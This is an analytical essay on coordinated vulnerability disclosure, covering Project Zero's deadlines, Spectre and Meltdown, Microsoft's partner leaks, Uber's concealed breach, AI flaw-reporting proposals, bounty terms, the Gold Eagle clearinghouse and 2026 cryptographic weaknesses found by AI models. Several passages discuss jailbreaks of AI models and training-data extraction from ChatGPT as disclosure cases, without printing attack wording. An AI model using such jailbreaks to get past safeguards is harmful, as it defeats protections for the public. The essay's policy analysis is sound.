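For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when vulnerabilities were disclosed. Many fixes took over six months and some vulnerabilities were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019). After the team introduced disclosure deadlines, one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years and another released security updates twice as often.

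Project Zero closed or published 1,927 cases between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days. They fixed another 238, or about four in five of the remaining 298, during the two-week grace period, which suggests that they were working towards the deadline. The other 60 became public without a fix. These are Google's own figures, and there is no comparison group. Google also concedes that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come at the expense of other fixes.

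Project Zero is in a similar position to OpenAI and Anthropic when they tested each other's models, because its staff hold damaging information about Google's competitors. They normally keep their reports from the rest of Google until publication, even when Google depends on the flawed product. They report flaws in Google's own products through the same channels as outsiders. Vendors have to trust Google to follow these rules, but they can check the public record to see whether Google's products get the same deadlines as everyone else's.

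In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces each report within about a week of making it. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). It is meant for companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may have a fix ready for months before phone makers pass it on, and the phone makers can't ask for a fix they don't know about.

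### Spectre and Meltdown

Project Zero had extended its deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases by mid-2025. Its longest listed extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws in processor design. They became public 216 days after Project Zero reported the first of them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The normal deadline would have been 30 August. The world's processors could not be replaced, so operating system makers had to write software that worked around the flaws.

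The largest companies learned of the flaws early, and Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google's other teams had months to prepare. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had also told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government's cyber response team because it had seen no sign of attacks.

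CERT/CC, which exists to coordinate such cases, learned of the flaws when the public did. It first advised people to replace their processors, then changed this to installing updates. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, also had no warning, and neither did many smaller cloud companies, whose customers faced the same danger as Amazon's. Some companies that distribute the Linux operating system did know in advance, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that Intel had kept them apart, so each began its own fix without knowing what the others were doing.

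The companies had agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them making a large, urgent change without a convincing explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote to a public mailing list that his company's chips did not need the change, and in explaining why, he hinted at the nature of the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel processors had a serious design flaw, and the companies published the next day, six days early.

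Some of the fixes were not ready. Microsoft had to suspend an update that stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting, and Intel told customers to stop installing one that caused unexpected restarts. The loss of six days may have contributed to these problems, although Intel had already had seven months to prepare.

The secret lasted a long time considering how many people knew it. The greater failure was in how Intel chose whom to tell. It told the companies it needed and some of its biggest customers, so a firm's chance to prepare depended mostly on its size. That also gave large cloud companies a competitive advantage, intentionally or not. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share embargoed reports with third parties, citing inconsistent criteria for inclusion, leaks and slower fixes.

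### Microsoft's early notices to security firms

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes. Their products can then block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the update. Members sign confidentiality agreements.

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code for exploiting it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own test material in the code. Microsoft traced the leak to a member of the programme, the Chinese firewall maker Hangzhou DPTech, and expelled the company in May.

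The evidence of a leak was less clear in 2025. That July, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups backed by the Chinese state. According to Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security company in the programme, Microsoft had notified members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first known attacks came on 7 July, a day before Microsoft released its first fixes. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the information.

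The dates are suspicious, but the attackers might have found the SharePoint flaws independently. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, so other people knew they existed. In August Microsoft restricted the programme without revealing what its investigation had found. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive sample attack code, only a written description when the fix came out. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws within 48 hours.

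A confidentiality agreement gives little protection if the law obliges a member to break it, so the new restriction is sensible even if nobody leaked anything in 2025. However, it means the Chinese members' customers are protected later than everyone else's. The programme's size also makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 members had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a particular secret, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent. The risk also grows with the number of "trusted partners" that the US government and AI developers choose for early access to a model.

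### Uber's payment to its attackers

In November 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws and normally paid at most $10,000. In return, the hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data.

Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, did not tell the Federal Trade Commission about the theft, although the commission was already investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach. Uber's new management made the theft public in November 2017. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony, and the judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

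Bounties often require the finder to keep quiet, which is reasonable while the vendor is writing a fix. Here the requirement had no such purpose, because the data had already been stolen. Uber used bounty paperwork to make the theft look like research and hide it from a regulator. A contract could guard against this by allowing the finder to report to the authorities at any time and by setting a date when confidentiality ends.

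### Reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers have applied the software rules to AI. In 2023 a group that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini got ChatGPT to reveal passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. But they had to choose that deadline themselves, and less experienced researchers might not have known whom to tell or whether OpenAI would treat the tests as a breach of its terms.

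*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), written by specialists in software security, law and machine learning, proposes three remedies. The first is a standard flaw report that would identify the system and version, describe how to reproduce the flaw, and estimate how often it occurs and whom it could harm. Developers could then sort and compare reports more easily, and researchers would follow common rules on what they may do during a test.

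Their second proposal is that every developer accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including harmful behaviour and security holes, and give researchers a legal safe harbour. The developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and not to close their accounts. Bommasani and colleagues also support safe harbours, and they want a system for reporting harm that occurs after release because no safety policy can prevent all of it. A developer's promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company whose system the researcher accesses.

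The third proposal is a coordination centre that would pass a report of a flaw to everyone it might affect. A flaw can affect several developers because a jailbreak written for one model often works on others. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already warn each other, but an outsider who finds a jailbreak in Alder's model has no equivalent way to reach Birch, the smaller developers, or the companies that have built products on either model.

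Such a centre would face difficulties that CERT/CC mostly avoids. A software vendor can look up whether its product contains a faulty library, but somebody has to test whether a jailbreak works on Birch's model, perhaps a hundred times, because the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. It is also unclear when a jailbreak counts as fixed. If retraining cuts the success rate from 30 attempts in 100 to 2, Alder may reasonably want to close the case, but a patient attacker needs only one success. If a model can be downloaded by anyone, its developer cannot repair the copies already in use.

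Project Zero's case for publishing unfixed flaws is also weaker for AI. Project Zero argues that a typical report covers only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could have found another flaw. But a jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot. A disclosure deadline could still work if the centre published the developer's name, the kind of danger and the jailbreak's success rate on time, but withheld its wording for longer.

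### What bounty hunters may publish

Bounty terms show how much silence developers expect for their money. OpenAI's general disclosure policy and the special bounty it offered in 2025 for testing GPT-5's biological safeguards differ more from each other than might be expected of a single company:

| Programme | What it rewards | Confidentiality and publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | Flaws in its software and services | The finder keeps the details secret until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days |
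| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology bounty | One jailbreak that gets past the safeguards on ten biological questions; up to $25,000 | Applicants sign an agreement that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google, security flaws, including in AI products | Flaws in its software, but not ordinary jailbreaks | Google asks for reasonable advance notice and may refuse payment to a finder who gives none |

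Google's terms leave most of the decision about disclosure to the researcher, who loses at most the reward. OpenAI's general policy includes a target date, but researchers still need the company's permission. The biology agreement has no date. Secrecy is easiest to justify in biology, because a working jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But an agreement that covers findings as well as prompts could also stop a researcher from telling the public that the safeguards failed, or from warning Anthropic that the same jailbreak works on Claude.

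Google pays well for reports of flaws in its AI products, but it directs reports of jailbreaks to the feedback buttons in those products. It argues that a bounty is the wrong way to deal with a model's output, since fixing such behaviour takes long-term work across many reports. That may be true, but a researcher who reports a dangerous jailbreak this way has no deadline or reward and may not get a reply.

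### The government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

AI has also made it much easier to find flaws in ordinary software, and the people who fix them can't keep up. If five companies search the same free software project with AI agents, its volunteers may get five reports of one flaw and dozens of false alarms. Executive Order 14409, which also set up the voluntary review of covered frontier models, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate searches, find and confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate the distribution of fixes.

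The administration launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, on 14 July 2026, 12 days late. It brings together the White House, the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with software organisations and infrastructure companies, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration did not specify who would run its day-to-day operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but, like CERT/CC, has no power to order them.

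In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a reporting tool designed to recognise duplicate reports and help confirm genuine ones (Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises overblown but expected the clearinghouse to help somewhat with deciding which flaws to fix first. A lack of funding may keep it from doing more. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for the 2027 financial year.

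Companies also have reason to be cautious because a collection of unfixed flaws from many vendors would be valuable to any spy, and the NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, but a foreign vendor could still worry that the government would exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it. The government could ease this worry by publishing rules on who may see a report and allowing reports to be used only for repairs.

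### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In the most serious AI case so far, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December 2026 about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so every product that relies on the affected methods has them, and the companies could not fix them by simply repairing a product.

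The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a new kind of cryptography designed to resist future quantum computers. It uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

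*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private discussions began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal testing centre that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

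According to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request for a pause but could not establish whether every company had complied. The joint statement does not mention the request or announce a pause. It defends the testing as a way to learn what models can do before release and give defenders time to act.

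On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). In 2018, by contrast, Intel told its customers first, and the government learned from the news. This time two governments had the details, but the banks and software makers that would have to replace the weak methods had received only a general warning.

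Neither the companies nor the government named the methods affected or said whether the flaws break them or only weaken them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure messy and confusing, and describes online rumours that much of the internet was days or weeks from exposure. Project Zero's early notices also leave out technical details, but they name the product, so people can tell whether the warning concerns something they use.

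The confusion was worse because Anthropic had published unrelated findings on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum methods, including ML-KEM. The published attack would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. But a reader could easily have concluded that the NSA was telling everyone to move to methods Anthropic had just broken. Anthropic could publish the attack safely because no one can yet carry it out, whereas it had to withhold the other findings, which affect methods already in use.

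### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, accepts the need for secrecy about dangerous findings but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when it takes time to assess a discovery and prepare a defence.

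Her first argument is that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If experts stop trying, the method doesn't become any safer, and its users lose the chance to learn that it is weak. Her second is that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. A pause in America would not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness and keeping it secret. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in more cryptography because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but neither argument depends on that interest.

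The joint statement gives the second argument some support, because two companies working separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not revealed whether these were the same ones. Project Zero similarly defends its deadlines on the grounds that attackers often find the flaws its researchers report. If models as capable as these become common, the advantage of finding a weakness first may not last long.

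The NSA's best reply is that research inside an AI company also creates a risk of theft, because a foreign intelligence service that could not find the weakness itself might copy the proof or the model that produced it. Confining the work to a small team makes theft harder, and the team could keep looking for weaknesses. But a small secret team cannot provide the open scrutiny that Goldwasser's first argument depends on. At present, independent cryptographers cannot check whether the weaknesses are as mild as the companies believe, or look for related ones in other methods.

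Nobody has announced a date for releasing the details. A 45-day or 90-day limit would be too short, because the repair means replacing cryptography throughout the internet. CERT/CC's rules allow more time when a standard has to change. The NSA and the companies could release the information in stages, first naming the affected methods so that organisations know which systems to replace, then publishing the mathematics once the most important systems have been replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to be ready by mid-2027. A hospital with 15-year-old equipment may need much longer, and somebody will have to decide whether to wait for it before releasing the details.
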